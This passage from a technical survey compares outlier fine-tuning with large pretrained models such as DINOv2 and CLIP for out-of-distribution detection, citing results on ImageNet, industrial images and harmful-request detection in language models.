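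Outlier training has an advantage once the classifier is in use, because a classifier fine-tuned with FIG needs only its usual forward pass and a threshold on confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that some other detectors, including ASH and nearest-neighbour distance, took orders of magnitude longer than an ordinary forward pass. Nearest-neighbour detectors also have to store features of the training images. For a system that handles millions of images a day, a single round of fine-tuning may take less compute than running one of these detectors on every image.

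### Large pretrained models as an alternative

A model trained on a huge, varied set of images may represent unfamiliar objects well without outlier training. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, by training only a linear classifier on its features. In all their comparisons, it beat a network of the same size trained on ImageNet, on both near and far images. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, was much better on far images but gave mixed results on near ones.

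More recent work supports using pretrained features directly. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2 features outperformed previous detectors without fine-tuning. CLIP again failed on some tasks with very similar classes. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the approach to text and uses no class labels. Its detectors use a single set of features per input from frozen models such as DINOv3 for images and Qwen3 for text.

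Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, though. With the largest DINOv2 model that Li and colleagues tested, a confidence threshold accepted 56.2% of objects from outside ImageNet's classes, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet50. They found that even the best detectors made poor use of the model's features, and that about 5% of the error remained when a linear classifier was trained on the OOD images themselves.

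Some of the improvement may also come from pretraining that acts as outlier training. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose suddenly for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the OOD test images came, while accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. These models had already learned from images like the supposedly unfamiliar ones, so the test does not measure how well they would detect something new.

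Specialised images are a harder test for CLIP-based detectors. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images and tests three of these detectors on one of its simpler tasks, which involves almonds. They generally did worse than specialised detectors, and CLIP was also worse at classifying the familiar images. The paper concludes that such models cannot be a universal solution, because pretraining does not cover every specialised field. Real outliers are also likely to be scarce in specialised fields, so generated ones could be most useful there, but FIG's published tests include no data of this kind.

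Pretrained models can also benefit from outliers. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method trained on 50,000 ImageNet images and synthetic outliers close to the known classes. It reports better near-OOD detection than MCM and NegLabel, two CLIP-based detectors that need no such training. Methods trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet images typically detected near-OOD images better still, so the synthetic outliers did not usually make up for the smaller training set.

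For language models, a few well-chosen outliers can matter more than model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) treats harmful requests as out-of-distribution relative to ordinary requests for help. Without examples of harmful requests, the best detector across all models and layers had an AUROC of about 85%. Ten examples raised it to 94%, and larger models did better with these examples. The examples came from the same source as the test requests, which is the most favourable case for outlier training. FIG is for cases where nobody has even ten examples of the out-of-distribution inputs the classifier will receive.
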